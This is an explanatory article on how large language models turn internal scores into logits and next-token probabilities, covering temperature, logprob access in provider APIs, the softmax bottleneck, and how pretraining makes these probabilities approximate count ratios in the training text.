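# Interpreting next-token probabilities and logit values in large language models

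## How a language model turns text into logits and probabilities

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. For any text it receives, the model computes a score called a logit for every piece of text that could come next. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

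Developers often read a model's next-token probabilities as confidence scores, for instance to decide which automatic answers a person should check. Researchers use them to measure how well a model has learned a language and to study what happens inside it. Both uses depend on what the numbers represent, which isn't obvious from the word "probability". This section uses the prompt "The capital of France is" to show how a model produces them.

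### From text to a final vector

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually between ten thousand and a hundred thousand, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Byte-pair encoding, the common way to build the vocabulary, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, so frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, called the context, using its weights, which are the numbers set by training. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion weights.

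The model then looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand to ten thousand numbers. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) describes a simplified design in which the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because a word's meaning often depends on where it stands in the sentence.

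What happens next follows a design called the transformer, which nearly all current language models share. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of it that most later work on the inside of these models uses. At every position in the text a running vector, the residual stream, passes from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, then, the stream is a plain sum:

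$$\text{residual stream} = \text{token's starting vector} + \text{outputs of all layers so far}$$

The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It does so in a few steps:

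1. From the vector at the current position, the head computes a "query". From the vector at every position up to and including the current one, it computes a "key" and a "value".
2. It multiplies the query with each key, which gives one matching score per position.
3. It turns those scores into weights that add up to one, using the same softmax formula that appears again at the model's output.
4. It averages the values with these weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at the current position.

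Later positions always get a weight of zero, so a prediction never depends on the text it is predicting. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from (queries and keys) is separable from what it carries over (values). This makes it possible to study each half of a head on its own.

The other kind, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It expands the vector to about four times its width, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and compresses the result back to the original size.

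Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which a token's starting vector goes straight to the output. This model predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For the prompt about France, it would use only the last word, "is", and make the same prediction as for "My favourite colour is". A real model can favour "Paris" at that point only because attention heads have brought information about "capital" and "France" to the position of the last word.

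### From the vector to logits and probabilities

After the last layer, the model takes the residual-stream vector at the final position, rescales it to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of its row with the rescaled vector, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 logits at every step.

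A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Aboulalaâ explains the detour through logits as a matter of convenience. A network that had to output probabilities directly would have to keep every number above zero and the total at exactly one, whereas logits are free of both constraints and the softmax restores them at the end. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its next-token probability is

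$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the total one.

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens and, given the context "The capital of France is", the model assigned them logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability | Logprob |
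|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 148.41 | 0.930 | −0.072 |
| Lyon | 2 | 7.39 | 0.046 | −3.072 |
| the | 1 | 2.72 | 0.017 | −4.072 |
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.006 | −5.072 |

The exponentials add up to 159.52, and 148.41 divided by 159.52 is 0.930. (The four probabilities add up to 0.999 only because of rounding.)

The last column gives the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability. Model services that report probabilities usually report them in this form. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and less likely tokens have more negative logprobs (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Exponentiating the logprob gives the probability.

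Real output looks much like the toy table. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for programmers, has a small model sort news headlines into four categories. For "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut", the token "Art" had a logprob of −0.028 (97.23%) and "Sports" had −4.278 (1.39%). For a headline about a mayor and public transport, "Politics" had nearly all the probability, and the runner-up was "Polit", a fragment of the same word. Because the list contains tokens, two entries can be the beginnings of the same answer.

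Outsiders cannot always see these numbers. In *Using GPT-6*, a guide to a recent family of models, OpenAI instructs developers to remove any request for logprobs unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, which is not possible with GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the guide covers. Google may also have restricted logprobs. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user of its developer forum reports getting none from those models while an older one still returned them, though this is one person's experience. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and compute every logit directly, which is one reason so much of the research on these numbers uses open models.

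### Drawing a token

The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and choosing one token is a separate step. Aboulalaâ compares random sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into segments as long as the tokens' probabilities. The dart lands at a random point, and the token whose segment it hits comes next. In the toy example, "Paris" takes up 93% of the line, but about one dart in 22 lands on "Lyon". A program can instead always choose the most probable token.

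The chosen token is added to the context and the whole computation runs again, now for "The capital of France is Paris", where a full stop or a comma might be the most probable next token. The same context and weights give the same logits, so the variation between answers comes from the random sampling of tokens. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) illustrate this with the capital of Scotland in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*. From the same prompt, one run might produce "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh.", another "It is Edinburgh.", and another, through an unlucky draw, "Glasgow".

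Because an exponential is never zero, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, even absurd ones. Each implausible token has a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them. Aboulalaâ calculates that if they together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text is almost certain to include at least one. Everything after it then builds on the mistake. Services therefore commonly remove the least likely tokens before sampling, and often reshape the remaining probabilities by adjusting a setting called temperature. As a result, the chance that a product writes a given token can differ from the probability the model's softmax gave it.

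These steps are the same however a model was trained, but the resulting probabilities depend on its training. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Pretraining uses a penalty, called cross-entropy, that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards, as they do with chat assistants.

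### Three senses of probability

Softmax outputs always obey the axioms of probability, but this reveals little about what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that length and mass also obey these axioms when suitably scaled. We don't usually call those quantities probabilities. In ordinary use, "probability" has at least three senses that matter here.

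A long-run frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. A fair coin lands heads in half of a very long series of tosses, whatever anyone believes about it. A frequency is always measured over some class of cases, and it can change with the class. For example, the share of men who live to 80 differs from the share of non-smokers who do, and a man who does not smoke belongs to both groups.

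A sample estimate approximates a long-run frequency from limited data. If a fair coin comes up heads in nine of ten tosses, the estimate is 0.9, but the long-run frequency is still 0.5.

A degree of belief is how confident someone is that a statement is true. According to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, a person believes a statement to degree 0.7 if 70 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if the statement is true. People can have degrees of belief about events that happen only once, such as a particular election, even though there are no repetitions to count.

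We can still judge degrees of belief against frequencies. The philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a person who concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. He held that the best degree of belief for this person is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Such agreement is called calibration. A source of probabilities is calibrated if 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out true, and likewise for every other percentage.

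Aboulalaâ takes a figure like the 0.930 for "Paris" to be an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition. The toy example lends this some support. "The" and "a" together hold about 2.3% of the probability, and a sentence that begins "The capital of France is a" may well continue "city on the Seine", which casts no doubt on Paris being the capital. Yet a developer who accepts only answers above 90% is treating the number as something close to a belief. The first question to settle is therefore what the numbers mean. The second is whether they are calibrated and, if so, whether for the next token, the answer as a whole, or the facts.

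The third question is how far people can now explain the steps that lead from a context to a particular probability. Anyone who has the model can inspect every weight and intermediate vector, but seeing 175 billion weights doesn't explain why "Paris" got a logit of 5. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues worked out much of what happens in models with at most two attention layers, including the induction heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They wrote that they were still a very long way from doing the same for a large model.

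## What a logit value tells you and what it does not

In the toy example, the token "Paris" had a logit of 5 and a probability of 93%. Unlike the probability, the logit has no meaning on its own, because a logit of 5 can correspond to any probability, depending on the logits of the other tokens.

### Only differences between logits count

Suppose the model had given every token a logit 10 points higher: 15, 12, 11 and 10 instead of 5, 2, 1 and 0. Each exponential would be about 22,026 times as large, and so would their sum. For any constant $c$, the extra factor cancels:

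$$\frac{e^{z_v + c}}{\sum_u e^{z_u + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_v}}{e^{c}\sum_u e^{z_u}} = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, a property called shift invariance. If "Paris" had a probability of 93% before the shift, it still has 93% afterwards. The pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whatever the constant is, and the constant can differ from one context to the next.

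Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, use this freedom to reduce the damage from rounding a model's weights. Subtracting the same list of numbers from every row of the unembedding matrix moves all the logits for a given context by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. But it changes the stored weights, and some versions of the weights can be rounded with less effect on the predictions. Kadav and colleagues rounded the last layer of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to four bits per weight. They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Simple rounding gave a divergence of 1.23 from the original predictions. Applying a well-chosen shift before rounding reduced it to 0.35.

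Although the constant drops out, the difference between two logits has a precise meaning. Dividing one softmax probability by another removes the shared denominator, which leaves

$$\ln \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = z_a - z_b$$

The ratio on the left is the odds of token $a$ against token $b$, so the difference between their logits is the log of those odds. The logit for "Paris" is 3 points higher than the logit for "Lyon", and $e^3$ is about 20, so the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability of "Lyon". Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and a gap of 0.69 gives odds of about two to one.

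Unlike a probability, these odds do not depend on the rest of the vocabulary. If we add a fifth token, "located", with a logit of 5, the probability of "Paris" drops from 93% to 48%, even though its logit has not changed and it is still 20 times as likely as "Lyon". A token's probability can therefore fall entirely because of another token. Researchers who study the inside of models often avoid this problem by scoring behaviour with a logit difference. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the logit of a correct completion minus the logit of a contrasting completion of the same form, which here could be "Paris" minus "Lyon".

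Developers can also change logits directly. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting, `logit_bias`, that adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before sampling. A bias of −100 effectively bans the token. Adding 3 to "Lyon" would put it level with "Paris", at about 49% each. Adding 1 would multiply its odds against every other token by 2.72, but its probability would rise only from 4.6% to 11.7%. The same bias would raise a token that started at 50% to 73%.

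Statisticians use "logit" to mean the log-odds of an event, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Unlike a language model's logit, this value can be calculated from the probability alone. For "Paris" it is 2.59, while the model's logit is 5.

### Comparing logits across prompts

A token's raw logits are easy to misread when compared across two prompts. Suppose the model gave "Paris" a logit of 8 after "My favourite city is", with "Lyon" at 7, "the" at 7.5 and "a" at 6. The logit of "Paris" is 3 points higher than it was after "The capital of France is", yet its probability is only 47%. Part of the increase may be the arbitrary constant, and the logits of the competing tokens have also risen.

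Logprobs do not have the arbitrary constant. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\ln P(v) = z_v - \ln \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

so each logprob is the logit minus a number that is the same for the whole vocabulary. In the toy example this number is the logarithm of 159.52, or 5.072, which is why "Paris" had a logprob of −0.072 and "a" had −5.072. Anyone with the logprobs can recover every difference between logits. They cannot recover the 5.072, because infinitely many sets of logits produce the same logprobs.

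Centring, a common way to fix the constant, subtracts the average over the vocabulary from every entry. The toy logits average 2, so the centred values are 3, 0, −1 and −2. The toy logprobs average −3.072, and centring them gives the same four numbers. Centred logprobs equal centred logits even when the raw logits are secret, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this result to study models available only through a paid service.

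Centring makes comparisons across prompts safer, but a centred logit still doesn't measure confidence. In the toy example, a token with a centred logit of 3 has a probability of 93%. If another token also had 3 and the remaining two had −3, the first token's probability would be just under 50%. The zero point is also a little odd in practice, because the average includes tens of thousands of tokens that nobody would write in that position. The logprob is better for comparing how likely a token is after two different prompts.

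One type of model breaks shift invariance. Some designs pass each logit through a "soft cap" before the softmax, which keeps extreme values within a limit $s$:

$$z' = s \tanh(z/s)$$

Some models cap their logits using the function tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1. Kadav and colleagues identify Google's Gemma 4 as one of these models. If the cap were 10, the toy logits would become 4.62, 1.97, 1.00 and 0, and "Paris" would get about 90%. If every logit were 10 points higher before the cap, all four would land on the flatter part of the curve, between 7.6 and 9.1, and "Paris" would get only 48%. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore affects the prediction if it is done before the cap, but not after it, so a researcher who compares logits needs to know whether the software recorded them before or after the cap. To shift Gemma 4's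 last layer without changing its predictions, Kadav and colleagues had to add the removed amount back before the cap.

### Temperature

Adding a number to every logit changes nothing, but multiplying or dividing them all does. Temperature is the setting that does this. The program divides every logit by a positive number $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

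At $T = 1$, the probabilities are the ones the model learned to produce. At $T = 2$, the toy logits become 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" shrinks from 3 to 1.5.

| Token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 99.7% | 93.0% | 69.4% |
| Lyon | 0.25% | 4.6% | 15.5% |
| the | 0.03% | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| a | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
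| Odds of Paris against Lyon | 403 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

The tokens are in the same order in every column, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order. A program that always picks the most probable token will therefore write "Paris" at any temperature. A program that samples will write "Lyon" about once in 400 attempts at $T = 0.5$ and almost once in six at $T = 2$. As $T$ rises further, all four probabilities approach 25%, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%.

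OpenAI accepts temperatures from 0 to 2 on models that support the setting. The formula divides each logit by the temperature, which doesn't work at 0, so programs usually handle a temperature of 0 by always choosing the token with the highest logit.

The model's weights and the context are identical in all three columns, so the difference between 69% and 99.7% comes entirely from the temperature, which is set outside the model. A percentage is therefore incomplete without its temperature. A developer who sends only answers below 90% to a human reviewer would pass "Paris" at $T = 1$ and flag it at $T = 2$. Developers may also want to check whether a service calculates its logprobs before or after it applies the temperature.

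### What the sorted logits look like

Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits of real models from highest to lowest and looked for a pattern. They ran ten small models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), with up to 3 billion weights, on passages from ten Project Gutenberg books. In each context they kept the 2,000 highest logits. These fell close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank:

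$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \ln r$$

Here $z_{(r)}$ is the logit at rank $r$, $\mu$ is the line's value at rank 1, and $\alpha$ is its slope. The line explained about 99% of the variation in every model. Average slopes ranged from 1.41 to 1.70.

Adding a constant to every logit changes $\mu$ but not the slope $\alpha$, so the probabilities depend on the slope. At a slope of 1.5, the top token is about 2.8 times as likely as the second, 32 times as likely as the tenth and 1,000 times as likely as the hundredth. Probability falls as a power of rank, as word frequency does in large collections of text (Zipf's law). A temperature of $T$ divides the slope by $T$.

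A good fit to this line is weak evidence that a model has learned anything. When Narashiman and colleagues sorted random numbers in the same way, numbers from a bell curve fitted the line just as well, at about 99%. Two other kinds of random numbers reached 97% and 92%, and only evenly spread numbers did clearly worse, at 75%. Two Pythia models fitted the line at 99% before any training, when their weights were random.

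For this reason, the paper focuses on the slope. In the untrained Pythia models, the slope was about 0.2, close to the 0.3 for the bell-curve numbers. The fit became much worse early in training but recovered by step 512, when the slope was about 1.1. By the end of training, at step 143,000, the slope was about 1.6.

The slope also needs careful interpretation, because multiplying a set of random numbers by five multiplies their slope by five. Random numbers drawn from a wide enough bell curve would therefore match a trained model on both fit and slope. A rise from 0.2 to 1.6 mostly reflects the logits spreading out during training, which must happen in any model for it to favour some tokens over others. It is more surprising that models with different designs, vocabularies and training texts end up with slopes in such a narrow range. Narashiman and colleagues leave the reason open.

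The line also fits the top few tokens poorly. These usually matter most, but they are only a handful of the 2,000 points. If the slope were exactly 1.5 all the way to the most likely token, that token would always have about 38% of the probability, but it often has far more.

The line works better as a summary of the unlikely tokens. When Narashiman and colleagues kept the top 500 logits exactly and used the line for all the others, the result misplaced only about 3% of the probability. Keeping only the top 100 raised this to about 7%. The slope is a weak measure of confidence. Steeper slopes went with higher probabilities for the actual next word, but the correlation was only 0.11.

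### The limit set by the width of the last layer

A model cannot produce every possible set of logits. Llama 3 70B, for example, computes the logits for all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary from a final vector of only 8,192 numbers.

To see the restriction in an extreme case, suppose the final vector were a single number $h$, so that each token's logit was $h$ times a fixed weight. If the weights were 5, 2, 1 and 0, with 5 for "Paris" and 0 for "a", "Paris" would have the highest logit whenever $h$ was positive, and "a" whenever it was negative. No context could make "Lyon" the most likely token. With two numbers, the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix can point in different directions around a circle, so a final vector that points towards the "Lyon" row gives "Lyon" the highest logit. A longer vector in the same direction gives "Lyon" a higher probability.

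The general limit concerns rank, the number of independent patterns in a table of numbers. In a table of logits with one row for every context and one column for every token, the rank is at most $D$, the number of entries in the model's final vector. For a table of logprobs it is at most $D + 1$, because subtracting a different constant from each row can add one more pattern. Zhilin Yang and colleagues described this limit, now known as the softmax bottleneck, in 2018. If the table of true logprobs for a language has a higher rank than this, the model cannot match all of them, however well its other layers work.

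Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that the rank limit's effect on predictions is smaller than it sounds. They prove that, whatever the vocabulary size, a final vector with two numbers can put the right token first and bring its probability arbitrarily close to the correct value. They also cite a 2026 result by Ronen Basri and David Jacobs that extends this to groups of likely tokens. The rank limit is therefore a poor reason to distrust the 93% for "Paris". It mainly affects the fine detail among the less likely tokens.

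Godey and Artzi argue that the greater harm occurs during training. After each prediction, the training program calculates a gradient, a list with one entry per token that gives the direction and strength of the correction each logit needs. On the way back to the earlier layers, the unembedding matrix reduces this list to $D$ numbers, and any part of the correction that those numbers cannot represent is lost. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, the lost part, measured as a vector, was 95% to 99% as long as the whole gradient.

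That figure makes the loss sound worse than it is, because the lengths of the lost and surviving parts do not add up to 100%. The two parts are at right angles, like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. If the lost part is 95% as long as the original gradient, the surviving part is 31% as long. If the lost part is 99% as long, the surviving part is 14% as long. This agrees with the paper's other measurement, a similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between the original gradient and what remained of it.

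Two experiments test whether the loss matters in practice. In the first, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion weights on 11 billion tokens. The models differed only in the last layer, which passed information through a channel of between 32 and 4,096 numbers. The model with the widest channel reached the narrowest model's final result after 700 million tokens, a speed-up of about 16 times. Channels in normal use are far wider than 32, so the comparison between 2,048 and 4,096 is more relevant. The wider of those two models scored 0.55 points higher on average on standard tests.

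The second experiment used an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol, such as "A A A A". A transformer can represent this rule perfectly for a vocabulary of any size. But a model with a width of 576 learned it less well as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 symbols to 131,072, and none of the learning rates Godey and Artzi tried worked at the largest sizes. The amount of training text stayed fixed, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times in the largest. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from having fewer examples of each symbol. Godey and Artzi also tried three ways to preserve more of the gradient, but all three slowed training.

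A complete list of logprobs for a single step is enough to identify the model that produced it. A model rescales its final vector to a standard size before multiplying it by the last layer's weights, so its centred logits lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse, and each model has its own ellipse. When Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models, the output was always several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other model's.

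### Which services still report logprobs

Companies that sell access to models rarely provide such a complete list, and some now provide none of it. Dong's 2025 guide covers logprobs in Google's Gemini. In autumn 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that gave access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models. Their description leaves out Gemini, but it does suggest that Anthropic, which makes Claude, offered none.

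OpenAI has since narrowed access further. GPT-6 Astra reports no logprobs and also does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Sol either, so it too reports no logprobs. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI.

Where OpenAI returns logprobs, it limits how many alternatives it lists for each token. The maximum was five when OpenAI published its tutorial in December 2023. It has since risen to 20, according to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a reference page for the company's Java software.

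Google's limit is also 20, according to the documentation of LangChain, a programming library that connects to many companies' models. That page does not specify which Gemini models accept the request, and the forum report about Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash suggests that some recent ones do not. Fireworks and Together, which host models, let the developer choose how many logprobs to receive per token, according to LangChain's page for each company.

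A list of 20 logprobs gives the exact odds between any two tokens on it, and subtracting the listed probabilities from 1 gives the combined probability of all the other tokens. Centring requires the average over the whole vocabulary, which the list doesn't provide. Finlayson and colleagues point to a way around this limit on services that also offer `logit_bias`. A developer can add a known bias to an unlisted token to bring it into the list, then subtract the bias from its log-odds against another token. Repeating this for every token would recover the full set of logprobs, but could take thousands of requests for a single prediction.

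## What pretraining makes the probabilities estimate

An untrained model has random weights, so its probabilities have nothing to do with language. Pretraining connects them to language by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the cross-entropy penalty. The form of that penalty determines what the probabilities estimate.

### From cross-entropy to a ratio of counts

At each position in the training text, the penalty is the negative logprob of the token that came next. If the model assigned that token a probability of 93%, the penalty is 0.07; if it assigned 1%, the penalty is 4.6. Cross-entropy is the average of these penalties over the whole text.

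Suppose the context "The capital of France is" occurs ten times in the training text, followed seven times by "Paris", twice by "a" and once by "the". The model has to make the same prediction all ten times, because it receives the same context each time.

| Prediction | Paris | a | the | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.099 |
| Too cautious | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.887 |
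| Same shares as the text | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.802 |
| Too confident | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.972 |

The penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the tokens' shares in the text. Predicting 100% for "Paris" would make the penalty infinite, because the other two tokens also occur and would have been assigned zero probability.

The same holds for any set of counts. If $p_v$ is the share of cases in which token $v$ followed the context, and $q_v$ is the probability the model gives it, the average penalty splits into two parts:

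$$-\sum_v p_v \ln q_v = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v + \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The first part is the entropy of the text at this point. It measures how varied the continuations are, and no model can change it. The second part is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the shares and positive otherwise. A model with unlimited capacity, able to give every context its own separate prediction, would therefore reach the lowest possible penalty with a ratio of counts:

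$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{times } v \text{ followed this exact context}}{\text{times this exact context occurred}}$$

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, calls this ratio the empirical next-token distribution.

Training adjusts the logits to reduce the average penalty. The slope of that penalty with respect to a token's logit is $q_v - p_v$, the model's probability for the token minus the token's share. For the overconfident prediction in the table, the slope is +0.20 for "Paris" and −0.15 for "a", so a training step lowers the first logit and raises the second. These adjustments stop only when the probabilities match the shares.

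The logarithm is essential here. If the penalty were 1 minus the probability of the actual token, predicting 100% for "Paris" would give the lowest average penalty, 0.30, compared with 0.46 for predicting the true shares. Aboulalaâ points out that, apart from rescaling, the logarithmic penalty is the only one that depends solely on the probability of the token that occurred and is lowest on average when the prediction matches the true distribution.

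### How closely real models match the counts

No real model can set its prediction for each context independently, because all contexts share the same weights and a correction for one changes the predictions for others. Izzo measured how close trained models still come to the counts, using Pythia, a family of open base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Izzo used the counting tool from *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), an index that can find how often a string occurs in more than a trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average.

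Izzo drew a stratified sample of 83,963 contexts, with similar numbers from each combination of length (1 to 64 tokens) and frequency (from under ten occurrences to over a million), wherever the Pile contained enough of them. A purely random sample would have been nearly useless. Pythia models process up to 2,048 tokens at once, so about 99% of random contexts would be longer than 20 tokens. Most contexts that long occur only once in the Pile, so their count ratio is 100% for whichever token followed.

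For each one, Izzo compared the model's probabilities with the count ratios using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v |p_v - q_v|$$

This is the amount of probability you would have to move between tokens to make the two distributions identical. It is 0 if they already match and 1 if they have no token in common. For the overconfident prediction in the table, it is 0.20, because 20 percentage points would have to move from "Paris" to the other two tokens.

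In 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, or about half a percentage point of probability. The other 80% had a long tail of larger distances, some close to 1 even at the end of training. Agreement generally improved with model size and with training.

The 20% is a share of Izzo's sample, and frequent short contexts are much rarer in ordinary text. Many of the good matches were also easy. In the tenth of contexts that the 12-billion-weight model matched best, the median context was 32 tokens long and occurred about 22,000 times, and the next token was nearly always the same. One of the closest matches was a full stop, a blank line, "A:" and a line break, a common question-and-answer layout that occurred 7.2 million times. Matching a ratio close to 100% shows that a model has learned a template, which is weaker evidence that it reproduces ratios like 70 to 20 to 10. Some contexts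 with varied continuations also matched well, such as the markup `-type="table-fn`, where the distance was only 0.01.

Much of the disagreement comes from sampling noise in the counts. In the worst-matching tenth of contexts, the median one occurred only twice. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurred once, so the count ratio gives 100% to a single token, while the 12-billion-weight model spread its probability about as widely as an even split among 470 tokens. The distance between the two distributions was 1.00, but the model's prediction is more sensible. Perfect agreement is therefore not desirable for rare contexts. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that fitting training text more closely than its inherent entropy allows makes a model worse at predicting new text.

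Randomness in training also causes some of the disagreement with the counts, mainly in small models. Izzo compared runs with the same design and training text but different starting weights and data order. At 70 million weights, two runs differed from each other more, on average, than the model differed from the counts. For the two larger models in this comparison, the runs were closer to one another than to the counts, so most of their disagreement with the counts must be systematic.

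The rank limit of the last layer seems to explain little of the gap between the models' probabilities and the counts. Izzo fitted a table of logits directly to the counts, without a transformer but with the same rank limit as the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The table came far closer to the counts than any trained model did. But the table had to fit only about 84,000 contexts, whereas a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training, so a larger test might still find an effect.

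Frequent contexts with many possible continuations surprised Izzo most. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the distance between the model's probabilities and the counts tended to increase with entropy (a rank correlation of 0.81 for the 12-billion-weight model). For example, the code fragment `@Expose private String`, which comes before a name chosen by the programmer, occurred 14,151 times and had a distance of 0.79. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large distance with that many observations. The model's probabilities were even more spread out than the counts. The distance was smaller for longer contexts of this kind, and Izzo suggests that more input may let a transformer express a wider range of predictions.

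The way training splits up text may also contribute. A Pythia model reads the training text in windows of 2,048 tokens and predicts each token from everything since the start of the window. `@Expose private String` has nothing before it only when a window starts there, which would be about seven times in 14,151 occurrences. Otherwise, the earlier code helps the model predict the name. Izzo counted only the occurrences at the start of a window, but the models matched those counts less well than the full ones. Counts taken 1 or 1,024 tokens after the start gave almost the same distances, so the models had not learned special predictions for the start of a window. This leaves open how much the missing earlier text matters for short, open-ended contexts.

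Pythia models are small by current standards, and the two largest had a known fault in their starting weights. It is unknown whether the best current models show the same pattern, because the test requires their complete training text.

### Contexts that never occurred

A count ratio exists only for contexts that occur in the training text, and most prompts do not. Aboulalaâ calculates that there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, so any collection contains almost none of them.

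Older language models, called n-gram models, predict from counts, but they use only the last few words. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A model that counts three-word sequences uses only "city in" and ignores "London". Liu and colleagues instead used the longest ending of each context that occurred anywhere in a collection of 360 billion tokens. In new documents, that ending had a median length of six tokens. Estimates from these counts gave the correct next token more than half the probability in 47% of cases.

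Even a single sentence is often missing from much larger collections. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found 826 (41%) of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers in the roughly 6 trillion tokens used to pretrain the open model OLMo 3. Across the collections they studied, prompts without a full match shared stretches averaging only 6.5 to 8 tokens with the training text. A request to a chat assistant is often much longer than one everyday sentence, which makes an exact match less likely.

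For a new context, the count ratio is zero divided by zero, but the model still produces a probability. It can do so because contexts with similar continuations lead to similar final vectors, as Aboulalaâ explains, so what the model learned from one context carries over to others. It can also use patterns within the prompt. Izzo's sample contains a hint of this in rare but predictable contexts, such as numbered lists and error listings from crashed programs. There, the 12-billion-weight model often gave the observed next token a moderate probability, although it had seen the exact string too rarely to memorise it. Such a probability is a generalisation from related text, and nobody has measured the corresponding frequency.

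### Compared with an ordinary estimate

If a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults a question and 520 answer yes, the estimate is 52%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. A model's 52% probability for a token looks similar but lacks most of what makes the poll's figure interpretable.

The pollster can name the population, for example the adults of one country. For a language model, Aboulalaâ describes the ideal population as all text in a language, with the training text as a random sample from it. Real training text is far from a random sample. Developers choose and filter the sources, and blocks cut from the same article are not independent. The text also contains many duplicates. When Barmina and colleagues traced long passages that models had copied word for word, the openings of those passages usually occurred several times in the training text, and often dozens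 of times. This is like interviewing some people dozens of times. A model therefore approximates the frequencies in one particular collection of text.

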